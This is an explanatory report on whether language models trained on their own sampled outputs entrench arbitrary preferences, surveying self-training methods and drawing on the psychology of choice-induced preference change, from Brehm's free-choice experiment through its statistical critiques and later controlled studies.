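# Whether agents trained on their own past choices entrench arbitrary preferences

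## The question and the ways a model learns from its own choices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, increasingly learn from text they produced themselves. Developers generate answers with a model, then train the same model further on some or all of them. Some of these answers contain choices that could just as easily have gone the other way. Such choices might average out over training, or training might turn one of them into a lasting preference.

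Suppose a model has to choose between two names for a software project, Heron and Maple, and nothing in the brief favours either. It chooses Heron. A year later, a different team that has never heard of the first project asks the same model or its successor for a name, and both names are available. What would make it choose Heron again?

It might do so by luck, or because it leaned towards Heron all along, in which case the first choice had no effect. This report is concerned with *entrenchment*, in which the past choice itself makes the same choice more likely later, and the effect lasts beyond the situation in which the model made that choice. Since Jack Brehm's experiments in the 1950s, psychologists have proposed a similar effect in people, where choosing an option makes a person like it more and like the rejected one less. Critics reply that a choice may only reveal a preference the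 person already had.

### Where the first choice comes from

A model's *policy* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outputs for a prompt. The model builds each output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats each token as a separate action that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. *Sampling* means drawing an output at random according to these probabilities. If the policy gives the project name Heron 60 percent and Maple 40 percent, ten fresh runs will yield about six Herons, and the one run that named the project could have produced either name. That first choice is only partly random, because the probabilities came from earlier training.

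A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the odds before the model samples an option. At temperature 1 the model samples from its policy unchanged. At 0.5 a 60–40 lean becomes roughly 69–31, and at zero the model always takes the most likely option. Anyone who watched only the zero-temperature answers would see Heron every time and might infer a firm preference when the policy favors Heron only slightly, so repetition alone is weak evidence of entrenchment.

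A model has little choice about most tokens. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, distinguishes "lock" positions in computer code, where syntax leaves almost no doubt about what comes next, from "fork" positions, where several continuations are plausible. For example, a function might open with a loop or a recursive call, and each leads to a different solution. The project name is a fork in this sense, and the rest of the model's text has to continue from whichever name it samples.

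### Equal by what standard

A preference is *arbitrary* when it favours one of several options that are equally good by the relevant standard, so that a different starting point could have produced a different preference. Whether a preference is arbitrary therefore depends on the standard. If a brief asks only for a short, pronounceable project name that nobody else uses, Heron and Maple are equally good, but Heron is the better name if the project tracks wading birds. Similarly, two sorting routines that pass every test get the same grade if the grader only runs the tests, but the faster one is better for a user with a very large file.

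An arbitrary preference can be strong and non-random. A model might choose Heron over Maple nine times in ten because of how often each word happened to appear in its pretraining text, and the preference would still be arbitrary if Maple served the purpose just as well.

The first choice can also change the standard for later ones. Once Heron appears in the documentation and on the invoices, renaming the project costs money, so a model has a good reason to keep the name for that project. The example therefore needs a second, unrelated project, where consistency with the first has no value and any preference for the old name must have another cause.

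### How a choice gets back to the model

The most direct way for a choice to reach the model again is through the conversation itself. As long as the word "Heron" remains in the context, the text the model reads before it writes the next token, it affects everything that follows. How much remains there depends on the product's design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report on its model family, describes two arrangements. When the model works with tools, it keeps all its earlier reasoning for the whole conversation. In ordinary chat, it discards that reasoning whenever the user sends a new message. An agent with tools could therefore still read its reasons for choosing Heron, while a chatbot would have only the answer. In both arrangements, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change, and the influence ends with the conversation.

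A stored memory lasts longer, though the weights again stay frozen. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the memory systems of agents, which are models that act over many steps with the help of tools. At each step, the system searches an external store of material from past sessions, retrieves whatever looks relevant, and places it beside the current instructions. The store may hold a raw log, a corrected version of the log, or a general rule distilled from many logs. This difference matters a lot for arbitrary choices. A log entry recording that the March project was named Heron describes only that project, whereas a rule to name projects after birds would carry one arbitrary choice into every later project.

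Training changes the weights, so its effects survive even when someone deletes the conversation and the memory. Four methods recur in the research.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard form as training on examples that are fixed beforehand and that the model did not produce.

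*Self-distillation* is fine-tuning a model on outputs that it, or an earlier copy of it, produced. If the training file contains the Heron answer, the training makes Heron more likely. Some researchers use the term for a more elaborate setup. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes it as one model acting as both student and teacher, where the teacher copy gets extra information, such as a worked solution, that the student never sees. In that setup, both the extra information and the model's own choice shape the result.

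*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as a simpler way to reach the same goal as reinforcement learning from human ratings. The responses may come from the model itself or from elsewhere. If a rater had to pick one of two drafts and chose Heron for no reason, the pair still records a preference for Heron.

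*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model samples several answers to a prompt, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it.

Training is *on-policy* when the samples come from the model's current policy, so the model's current preferences affect what it learns from. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, apply the term strictly. A response that was on-policy when developers collected it stops being on-policy as training changes the model. The distinction matters because on-policy training cannot reward an answer the model never gives. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, used groups of eight samples in its GRPO runs. With groups of that size, a policy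 that chooses Maple 40 percent of the time will include it in about 98 groups out of 100. A policy that chooses it 1 percent of the time will include it in about 8, and training has no chance to favour it in the other 92.

A model that learns from its own samples does not necessarily learn its own preferences, because something else may determine which samples become more likely. In the last stage of DeepSeek's pipeline, the student model writes the text, and specialist models supply the probabilities that it should match. If the specialists give Maple a higher probability than Heron, a student that keeps writing Heron will move towards Maple.

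Results also do not always carry over between methods, even when both start from the model's own samples. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with fine-tuning on only the model's correct answers. With the same curated prompts and automatic checker, GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher, and three rounds of fine-tuning closed only about 30 percent of the gap. The comparison covers one synthetic counting task and one small model, so the size of the gap may not generalize. Still, it is a reason not to assume that findings about fine-tuning on a model's own answers apply to reinforcement learning.

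A model can also learn from its own choices less directly, through the public internet. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, note that models now fill the web with text that developers will use to train later models. Heron could return in a later model this way without anyone planning it.

### How common this training has become

Models are now routinely trained on their own output. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, described a gradual shift towards models that generate data, filter it and learn from what remains. *WildTrace* trained the openly published Olmo 3 model with SFT, DPO and then GRPO, which by design uses the model's own samples. Song and Zheng report that Nemotron-Cascade 2, a recent Nvidia model, used versions of itself from earlier in training as teachers, including the version that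 had only been through SFT.

DeepSeek-V4 learns from its own outputs more than most models do. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists, each with fine-tuning and then GRPO, and then merged more than ten of them into one model by training that model on text it had generated itself. For tasks with no simple automatic check, the same network writes the answers and judges them. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring more robust and requires only a small set of human annotations. However, the writer and judge could share a bias, with little outside feedback to correct it.

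Computing budgets support this too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, an influential reasoning model of early 2025, at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used for the underlying model's initial training. It describes the share as growing since then, and by 2026 single experiments on how such training scales could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours.

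Developers train models on their own output partly because good outside data is running short. *Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training* notes this shortage and warns that a model can get worse if developers feed its output back without checking it. It proposes training the model to criticise its own data over repeated rounds, so that its abilities to generate and to judge improve together.

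Zhang and colleagues left out the criticism. They sampled one solution from the model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned the model on those solutions without checking whether they were correct. One 30-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate on a standard coding benchmark rose from 42.4 to 55.3 percent. Wherever a solution could have continued in several ways, the training data contained only the continuation that happened to be sampled.

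The results suggest that this procedure did not narrow the model to a single approach. On hard problems, the share that the model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1 to 54.1 percent, a bigger gain than at the first attempt. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that useful variety at the forks survived, and it is decent evidence that the model still had more than one route to a working program. But it doesn't show that the model still chose between equally good routes in the same proportions, since a 60–40 split could drift to 80–20 without lowering the score.

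Other results are too mixed to support a general rule. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes both the long record of success with such methods and *model collapse*, in which repeated training on self-generated output degrades a model until it forgets the original data. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) tested models that continued training on unfiltered text they had generated from an empty prompt. A model's own text helped it more than text from other models did, and the training amplified behaviour that the model already supported latently. Although this resembles entrenchment, it provides little evidence about whether self-training entrenches arbitrary preferences, because strengthening a latent ability is different from strengthening a preference between two equal options.

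Some developers now train models in a fully closed loop. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a model writes its own problems, checks them, trains on them and repeats, carrying its weights over from round to round. The teacher is a slow average of the student's past weights, which is meant to keep only improvements that persist. An arbitrary preference that persisted would presumably be kept too. The alternative is *reinitialization*, in which each round starts from the same original model, so a preference can pass to the next round only through the data.

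### Four things that can happen to a choice

Roe and colleagues use three terms for what can happen to a tendency under repeated training: *amplification* if it grows, *maintenance* if it stays roughly level, and *decay* if it shrinks. The model's behavior may also come to reflect its *prior*, the lean it had before it saw the data in question, rather than the choice. This is easy to mistake for any of the three.

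The outcomes are hard to tell apart in a single run. Suppose the share of Heron answers rises from 60 to 80 percent over several rounds. Training may have amplified the early choice, or the model may have drifted towards a name it would have favoured from any starting point. A second run that starts with a lean towards Maple separates the two explanations. The table gives invented figures for the final share of Heron answers in each run.

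| What happened to the choice | Run that began at 60% Heron | Run that began at 40% Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened (amplification) | 90% | 10% |
| Merely kept (maintenance) | 60% | 40% |
| Lost (decay) | 50% | 50% |
| Replaced by the prior | 80% | 80% |

The end state still depends on the starting state only in the top two rows. If the prior is even, the bottom two rows are the same.

To detect maintenance, an experimenter also has to measure the policy before the first choice, or keep a copy of the model that never made it. Suppose the policy stays permanently at 60–40 after one round of training on the Heron answer. If it was at 50–50 before the model first answered, the choice has become entrenched, even though the preference didn't grow after that round. If it was already at 60–40, the choice had no effect.

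## Brehm's free-choice experiment and the selection objection

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm measured people's preferences for household goods before and after a choice to test whether the choice changed their preferences. For the next fifty years, psychologists took results like his as evidence that choices do change preferences. But a rating is an imprecise measurement, and the choice that follows it reveals part of what the rating missed. An experimenter who overlooks this can find an apparent change in preferences that stayed the same.

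### The experiment

Brehm recruited 225 women students at the University of Minnesota for what they believed was paid consumer research. Each woman inspected eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio, and rated how desirable each was to her from 1 to 8. She could then choose one of two articles as payment. The experimenter pretended to read the pair off a random schedule, but he had picked it based on her ratings. She had always rated one article fairly high, at about 5, 6 or 7. The other was about one point lower for some women and two or three points lower for others.

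As soon as she chose, he put the article back in its box, tied the box with string and set it beside her belongings so that she would believe it was hers. It was not, and two or three women resented this when he explained the experiment at the end. She then read short reports on four of the articles, which gave invented good and bad points. For about half the women, the four included the two they had chosen between. Finally, with everything out of sight, she rated all eight articles again. Thirty of the 225 women made no choice and received an article as a gift.

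Brehm was testing a theory of his adviser, Leon Festinger. Suppose a woman has chosen the toaster over the radio. She still knows the radio's good points and the toaster's bad points, which clash with her choice. Festinger called this clash *dissonance* and held that people try to reduce it. She can't easily undo the choice, but she can come to think better of the toaster and worse of the radio. Her ratings of the two should therefore move apart after the choice, and they should move further if they started out close, because a strong rival creates more dissonance. Brehm also expected the reports to help reduce dissonance, since they supplied new points in favour of the chosen article.

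Daryl Bem's self-perception theory also predicts this movement. It holds that people learn what they like partly by observing what they choose. In both this theory and dissonance theory, the choice causes the change in liking.

### How to compute spreading

The *spreading of alternatives* is the rise in the chosen item's rating plus the fall in the rejected item's rating. If the chosen toaster goes from 6.0 to 6.3 and the rejected radio from 5.2 to 4.5, the spreading is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0.

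Brehm also corrected for regression to the mean. A very high or very low first rating is partly due to chance, so the second rating tends to be closer to the average even if the person's opinion hasn't changed. He estimated this shift from the articles that were not part of the choice and subtracted it. The corrected changes were as follows.

| Distance between first ratings | Reports covered the pair | Chosen article | Rejected article | Spreading |
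|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 point | No | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| 2 to 3 points | No | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| About 1 point | Yes | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| 2 to 3 points | Yes | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

All the spreading figures except the 0.11 differ reliably from zero. Close pairs spread more than distant ones, as Festinger's theory implies, though the difference was significant only among women who had read about their pair. Reading the reports did not increase the spreading. Ownership doesn't explain the results, because the gift articles showed a corrected change of zero.

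By accident, some women had to choose between two similar articles, such as the toaster and the coffee-maker. Brehm used these cases to test a rival explanation, that people push the ratings apart to escape the discomfort of a hard decision. When the articles in a close pair were similar, a larger share of women reported conflict than when they were dissimilar (88 percent against 63), but a smaller share showed the predicted change (27 percent against 59). He took this as evidence for dissonance, which should be low when the two articles have most of their good points in common. The evidence is weak, because only 11 women had a close choice between similar articles.

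The table leaves out 48 women who chose the article they had rated lower, about a quarter of those who had a choice. They were dropped so that the rest could be compared with the women who received a gift. Those women had not chosen or rejected an article, so a researcher can only measure whether their higher-rated article rose relative to their lower-rated one. Many later studies kept everyone, calculated spreading from whatever each person chose, and tested whether the average was above zero.

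Brehm checked the ratings of the women he had dropped. They had moved, if anything, towards the article each woman chose, and he concluded that leaving these women out could not account for his results. But the same movement would be expected if the choice had changed nothing.

### Jane and John

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), explain why with two imaginary people. Jane and John each rank fifteen items and then choose between the ones they ranked seventh and ninth. Jane chooses her seventh-ranked item, and John chooses his ninth.

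John may have ranked the items carelessly, chosen by mistake, been indifferent between the two, or changed his mind before choosing. He probably prefers the seventh item to the ninth less strongly than Jane does, and the choice didn't cause that difference. If both rank the items again, Jane is more likely to move her seventh item up, and John his ninth. The usual calculation counts both movements as spreading, because each favours the item the person chose. If the researcher drops John instead, the experimental group contains only people like Jane, while the comparison group still contains people like both.

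Chen and Risen turned this into a theorem with three assumptions:

1. Ratings are right on average. A person's rating of an item may be too high or too low, but the errors cancel out.
2. Preferences guide choices at least partly, so people are more likely to choose the item they like more.
3. Ratings are not a perfect measure of preferences.

Their conclusion was that a free-choice experiment will, on average, find positive spreading even among people whose preferences are perfectly stable.

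The proof starts from *D*, the gap between the two items' first ratings. If nobody's preferences change, the argument goes, the gap between their second ratings should also average *D*. But people who choose the higher-rated item like it more, relative to the other one, than people who choose the lower-rated item do. The second gap must therefore average more than *D* among people who chose the higher-rated item and less than *D* among people who chose the lower-rated one. A growing gap counts as spreading in the first group and a shrinking gap counts as spreading in the second, so both groups contribute a positive amount.

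The same mistake is easier to see when people choose twice. Egan, Santos and Bloom gave four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys a choice between two items they seemed to like equally, then a choice between the rejected item and a third they seemed to like just as much. In Chen and Risen's retelling, the items are an apple, a banana and a cherry. If a child takes the apple over the banana, only three of the six possible orders of preference remain: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. The cherry beats the banana in two of the three, so a child with fixed tastes and no noise should choose the banana about a third of the time, not half. The children chose the rejected item 37 percent of the time, which Egan, Santos and Bloom read as a sign that rejecting an item made children like it less. When the experimenters handed out the first item at random, the figure was 53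 percent.

### A worked example

We can calculate the size of the effect in a simple case. Let *d* be how much more a person truly likes item A than item B. Across people, *d* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each measurement of *d* adds independent noise with variance 1. There are three measurements: the difference between the first ratings, the impression that decides the choice, and the difference between the second ratings. The person chooses A if the impression is above zero and B if it is below. Suppose the first ratings tie.

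1. The tie makes a large *d* less likely but doesn't force it to zero, because noise may have hidden a real difference. As the noise and the true differences have the same variance, the tie halves the variance of *d*, from 1 to 1/2. Its mean stays at 0.
2. The impression behind the choice is *d* plus new noise, so its variance is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. One third of this comes from *d*. On average, then, *d* is a third of whatever the impression was.
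3. If the person chose A, the impression was above zero. The average of the positive half of a normal distribution with variance 3/2 is √(3/2) × √(2/π) = √(3/π), or about 0.98.
4. The expected value of *d*, given that the person chose A, is therefore 0.98 / 3, or about 0.33. Noise in the second ratings averages out, so these will also favour A by about 0.33. If the person chose B, they will favour B by the same amount.

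The first ratings were equal, so the whole 0.33 counts as spreading, even though *d* never changed. Expected spreading is above zero here only if choices depend on *d* and the first ratings contain error. If people chose by tossing a coin, their choices would carry no information about *d*, and the expected spreading would be zero. It would also be zero if the first ratings were exact, because a tie would then mean that the person was indifferent.

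The calculation doesn't depend on the order of events, so the answer is still 0.33 if the person gives the second ratings before making the choice. This suggests running an experiment in that order.

### Spreading before the choice

Chen and Risen asked 80 students at the University of Chicago to rank fifteen art prints, and later to rank them again. Each student also chose between the two prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking, as in an ordinary free-choice experiment. The other half made it after the second ranking, and until then had chosen only between prints from outside the set.

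We will call the two halves the early and the late choosers. Dissonance can't explain any spreading among the late choosers, because they had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause the spreading. They couldn't have been preparing for the choice either, since they didn't know which pair they would be offered. Yet their rankings spread by 1.75 places on average, compared with 2.20 for the early choosers. Both figures were clearly above zero, and the difference between them was well within what chance could produce.

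Chen and Risen designed a second experiment to make dissonance more likely. Students in the first experiment had made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they chose, so any single choice may have mattered little to them. This time 100 students made one choice before the second ranking and one after it, and the experimenter promised them the print they chose each time. The table gives the average spreading for both experiments, measured in places on the ranking.

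| | Early choosers | Late choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, everyone | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Those who chose their seventh | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| Those who chose their ninth | 4.17 | 3.36 |
| Experiment 2, everyone | 1.94 | 0.94 |
| Those who chose their seventh | 1.31 | 0.61 |
| Those who chose their ninth | 4.18 | 2.00 |

Brehm would have dropped the students who chose the print they had ranked ninth. In the first experiment, the late choosers among these students moved their rankings by 3.36 places towards the print they would later choose. Brehm found that the women he had dropped also moved towards the article they chose, but this may have been the same kind of shift, which the choice didn't cause.

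These students' rankings also rule out the explanation that ranking one print above another is itself a kind of choice, which people then shift their opinions to justify. Everyone had ranked the seventh print above the ninth, so a need to justify the ranking would have pushed the seventh up for everyone. But among late choosers who went on to choose the ninth, the seventh went down.

Chen and Risen then analysed the first experiment as if they didn't know what the late choosers had picked. They dropped the early choosers who took their ninth print and compared the remaining 28 with all 40 late choosers. The difference was significant (*p* = 0.046), and an ordinary study would have reported it as evidence that choosing changes preferences. With nobody dropped, the gap between the seventh and ninth prints had shrunk slightly in both groups.

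The late choosers are a fair comparison only if their choices reveal about as much about their preferences as the early choosers' do. The available checks support this. In the first experiment, 30 percent of early choosers and 28 percent of late choosers went against their first ranking. The two groups' choices also disagreed with their second rankings about equally often.

The second experiment doesn't rule out a real effect. The spread was one place larger for early choosers than for late choosers, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06). Chen and Risen claimed only that the standard experiment can't show that choosing affects preferences, not that it has no effect. Their objection also doesn't apply to experiments in which everyone agrees to do the same thing, such as writing an essay against their own opinion, because the researcher doesn't sort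 people by what they chose.

### Simulated people with fixed preferences

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, tested the objection on simulated people, whose true preferences a researcher can set and keep fixed. In each experiment, ten simulated people rated 80 items on a 10-point scale, chose between pairs of items, and rated all the items again. Izuma and Murayama ran the experiment 10,000 times, with random noise in every rating and choice.

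The simulations reproduced much of what researchers had credited to dissonance. Chosen items gained on rejected ones when the two had tied at first. When people chose between items more than two points apart, there was hardly any spreading, as Festinger's theory also implies for an easy decision. When both items were attractive, most of the spreading came from the rejected item falling, and when both were unattractive, most of it came from the chosen item rising. Dissonance theory predicts this too, since rejecting something good and accepting something bad are the choices that most need justifying.

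More noise in the choices reduced false spreading, because the choices then revealed less about people's preferences. More noise in the ratings first increased it and then reduced it. With almost no rating noise, items with the same rating really are equally liked, and with a great deal, the second ratings hide any difference in liking. Izuma and Murayama point out that this also threatens comparisons between groups, since a group that shows less spreading may simply rate more consistently.

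Izuma and Murayama also pooled the four experiments that, in their view, had adequately controlled for the problem by then, including Chen and Risen's two. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. In an earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, it was 0.61. They conclude that choosing does change preferences but that earlier research substantially overestimated the effect. Because there were only four experiments, and calculating the effect for one of them required borrowing a figure from another, I would put more weight on the drop than on the exact size of the remaining effect.

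### A counterexample to the theorem

The theorem is false as stated. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, traced the error to the claim that the second gap should average the same as the first. When the first ratings of two items are far apart, noise has probably exaggerated the difference, so the second gap tends to be smaller even if nobody's preferences change. This is the regression to the mean that Brehm tried to subtract.

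Their counterexample satisfies all three assumptions. One item has a true value of 1, 2 or 3, and the other a true value of 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. Reported ratings are usually correct but sometimes one point too high or too low. People usually choose the item they prefer but occasionally choose the other. Suppose we look only at cases in which the second item's first rating was two points higher. If ratings are too high 20 percent of the time and too low 20 percent of the time, the gap between the second ratings averages about 1.67 instead of 2. If people also choose against their preference 10 percent of the time, the expected spreading is −0.2, so they would seem to like their chosen item less for having chosen it.

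Alós-Ferrer and Shi nevertheless agree that the free-choice paradigm is flawed, because an experiment meant to detect a change in preferences should find none in people whose preferences don't change. They also proved that part of the theorem holds. When the first ratings tie, as in the worked example, stable preferences always produce positive spreading, provided that tied items are not always equally liked and that the errors in ratings and choices are independent.

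The worked example shows both sides of the dispute if the first ratings are allowed to differ. The middle column below gives the spreading with everyone included. The last column follows the older practice of dropping people who chose the lower-rated item and comparing the rest with a group that made no choice.

| Gap between first ratings | Spreading, everyone counted | Excess over the no-choice group, after dropping |
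|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | no lower-rated item to choose |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 2 | −0.35 | 0.15 |

At a gap of 2 the false spreading is negative, as in the counterexample, because regression shrinks the gap in both groups. But dropping people still creates a false effect in the usual direction, because those who remain like the higher-rated item more than average. A correction for regression like Brehm's therefore doesn't remove that effect.

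Alós-Ferrer and Shi are more hopeful about the older research. They argue that if those studies had measured only a statistical error, some should have found negative spreading, but decades of experiments consistently found positive spreading. They acknowledge that negative results may have gone unpublished. Dissonance experiments also mostly use close pairs, for which the error is positive anyway, so consistently positive results are weak evidence that the effect is real. Experiments with a proper control provide better evidence.

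Sorting subjects by what they chose can make their preferences seem to have changed even if none did, and this applies to models as well as people. Suppose that, in a large batch of separately trained models, half answer Heron 70 percent of the time when asked for a project name, and the other half 30 percent. A researcher asks each model for a name, and later asks again in a fresh conversation. Overall, Heron comes up half the time on both occasions. But among the models that answered Heron first, 58 percent answer Heron again, because most of them come from the half that favored it from the start. Assigning the first answer at random would break the link between that answer and the model's existing preference.

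## Human studies that control for prior preference

After their critique, Risen and Chen listed four ways to avoid mistaking existing preferences for an effect of choosing. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) summarizes them. The experimenter can get everyone to make the same choice, control for what the choice reveals about preferences, remove that information from the choice, or manipulate the choice itself. Most experiments with such controls find that choosing changes preferences somewhat, but a large preregistered one found no effect.

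### Removing the flaw

One control is a group like Chen and Risen's late choosers, whose spreading Izuma and Murayama treat as a measure of the flaw. Subtracting it from the ordinary group's spreading leaves the effect of whatever the ordinary group did between the two ratings. That group made a choice, but they also looked hard at two similar things to work out which was better, and this comparison could change a rating even if the choice itself had no effect.

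In a *blind choice*, people also choose without thinking about the options. Johansson and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, in which people rated a long list of holiday destinations. The experimenters then flashed nonsense symbols on the screen, claimed they were two equally rated destinations shown too briefly to see, and asked people to choose one. The screen then showed two destinations and marked one as the person's choice. People rated that destination higher than before, but they didn't rate the other one lower.

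The choice was arbitrary, since people had nothing to base it on. Holden, another critic whom Johansson and colleagues cite, objected that someone who never compares the options is hardly choosing at all. The effect is also small and doesn't always appear. In the experiment reported in *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, 44 people chose blindly between landscape pictures they had liked equally, and neither picture's rating changed significantly. This is weak evidence against the effect, because if the true effect were 0.26 standard deviations, as in the four studies that Izuma and Murayama pooled, an experiment with 44 people would miss it about six times in ten.

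An experimenter can also let people choose freely and then mislead them about what they chose. Johansson and colleagues did this with a card trick, described below.

### The average effect

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that controlled for prior preference in some way. The average effect of choice on preference was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. When two groups differ by that much, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 61 percent of the time. Enisman and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones.

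The estimate is lower than the 0.61 from older, uncorrected studies. It is compatible with Izuma and Murayama's 0.26, given the uncertainty in both figures, and is based on more than ten times as many studies. It is therefore unlikely that the flaw explains the whole effect.

The pooled studies corrected for prior preference in different ways, which makes it less clear what the 0.40 measures. One correction, a comparison with people who choose later, leaves in the effect of thinking about the options, so the figure may overstate what an arbitrary choice does by itself. The studies were also small, averaging about 51 participants each, and tests for publication bias can miss it.

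### A test with lotteries

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested whether choosing alone changes preferences when people decide for real money and nobody deceives them. They preregistered the experiment, and the journal evaluated their plan before they collected any data.

Participants from an online panel in the UK each made 16 choices between two lotteries. Each of eight target lotteries appeared once in each half of the experiment. One target offered a 32 percent chance of £4.70 and paid £1.50 otherwise. In the first half, some participants saw it beside a lottery with the same prizes but a 27 percent chance of the larger one, so they chose the target. Others saw it beside a lottery with a 37 percent chance, so they rejected it. For the remaining participants, the alternative was better or worse because of its prizes. Whether a person chose or rejected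 the targets therefore depended on chance, and the choice showed only that the person preferred more money to less.

In the second half, each target appeared beside a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. The alternative to the £4.70 lottery paid £3.70 with 38 percent probability and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had chosen the targets earlier should now choose them more often. At the end, the experimenters drew one of the 16 choices at random and played out the lottery the person had picked.

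Of the 718 people with usable data, 132 chose a plainly worse lottery at least once in the first half, and the experimenters excluded them, as planned. A separate group did not see the targets until the second half.

| First half | People | Average number of targets chosen in the second half (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the targets | 298 | 6.05 |
| Rejected the targets | 288 | 6.02 |
| Had not seen the targets | 95 | 6.06 |

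The difference between the first two groups was far from significant (*p* = 0.37), and including the excluded people didn't change the result. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had aimed for 650 people after exclusions and ended up with 586, but the estimate was still fairly precise. The data are consistent with a difference of at most about four percentage points in how often people chose the targets.

Half of the pairs in the second half were easy, and people chose the target in nearly 90 percent of them, leaving little room for an increase. In the harder pairs they chose it only about 62 percent of the time, but the effect was not significantly larger there.

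The first choices involved no trade-off. Someone who takes a 32 percent chance of £4.70 over a 27 percent chance gives up nothing, so they have no dissonance to reduce. Alós-Ferrer and Granic therefore present the experiment as a test of *mere choice* and leave open whether choices like Brehm's, in which each option has its own good points, change preferences. The first choices also gave people little reason to think they especially liked the target, since almost anyone would have chosen the same way. Each person chose each target only once, so a habit had little time to form.

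### Swapped photographs

Johansson and colleagues showed 40 people, mostly students, 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked the person to explain why they had chosen it. In three of these, she used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

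People usually didn't notice the swap, and gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. People detected 11 percent of the swaps at once and another 9 percent while rating the faces. After the experiment, they said they had noticed something odd about a further 13 percent.

Participants rated both faces on a 10-point scale right after explaining their choice. Later they chose again from every pair, this time without any tricks, and finally they rated each face by itself.

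| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face the second time | 93% | 57% |
| Lead of the originally chosen face, first rating | 1.49 | −0.35 |
| Lead of the originally chosen face, final rating | 1.2 | 0.2 |

When the swap went undetected, people returned to their original choice only 44 percent of the time. But people with strong preferences may be better at noticing a swap, so this figure could have the same kind of selection bias as Brehm's. The 57 percent figure is more reliable because it includes every swap. The swap also didn't permanently reverse preferences, since people still rated the face they had originally chosen slightly higher at the end.

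The experimenter swapped half of the six pairs at random, so which face a person received was effectively random, regardless of which one they had preferred. Johansson and colleagues could therefore compare final ratings by which face people had received. The left face was rated 0.9 points higher than the right when people had received the left one, and 0.1 points lower when they had received the right one, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations.

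People had also looked longer at the face they received, and familiarity alone can make a face more attractive. To test whether this explained the result, Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment with 40 new people and no ratings. Half went through the same card trick and returned to their original choice after about 62 percent of the swaps. The researchers openly gave the other half one of the two photographs to look at for ten seconds. This group stuck to their choice 88 percent of the time after looking at the face they had chosen and 78 percent after looking at the one they had rejected.

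The gap between 62 and 78 percent suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. But the gap was barely significant, and the test treated 60 trials from 20 people as independent. The 10-point drop from looking at the rejected face was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out some effect of familiarity.

Some people may have noticed the swap and politely gone along with it. Johansson and colleagues doubt this, partly because in another study people's pupils widened when they detected a swap but not when they said they had seen nothing unusual. Researchers have also produced choice blindness with jam and tea in a supermarket, with opinions on moral issues, and with voting intentions a week before a national election.

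The experiments suggest that what people believe they chose can affect their later preferences more than what they actually chose. But the experiments don't separate the effect of this belief from the effect of defending the choice aloud, as Johansson and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has just listed a face's good points may like the face more for that reason alone.

### How long the change lasts

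Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, had people rate holiday destinations before choosing between them, immediately afterwards, and again two and a half to three years later. Choosing changed their ratings both times, and existing preferences could not explain the change. It occurred only when people had made the choices themselves.

According to Johansson and colleagues, these were blind choices like those in the 2010 experiment. The result is therefore the closest human parallel to the entrenchment of an arbitrary choice, since the choice had no basis and its effect lasted long after the experiment. But the choices were hypothetical, so the result may not carry over to decisions with real consequences.

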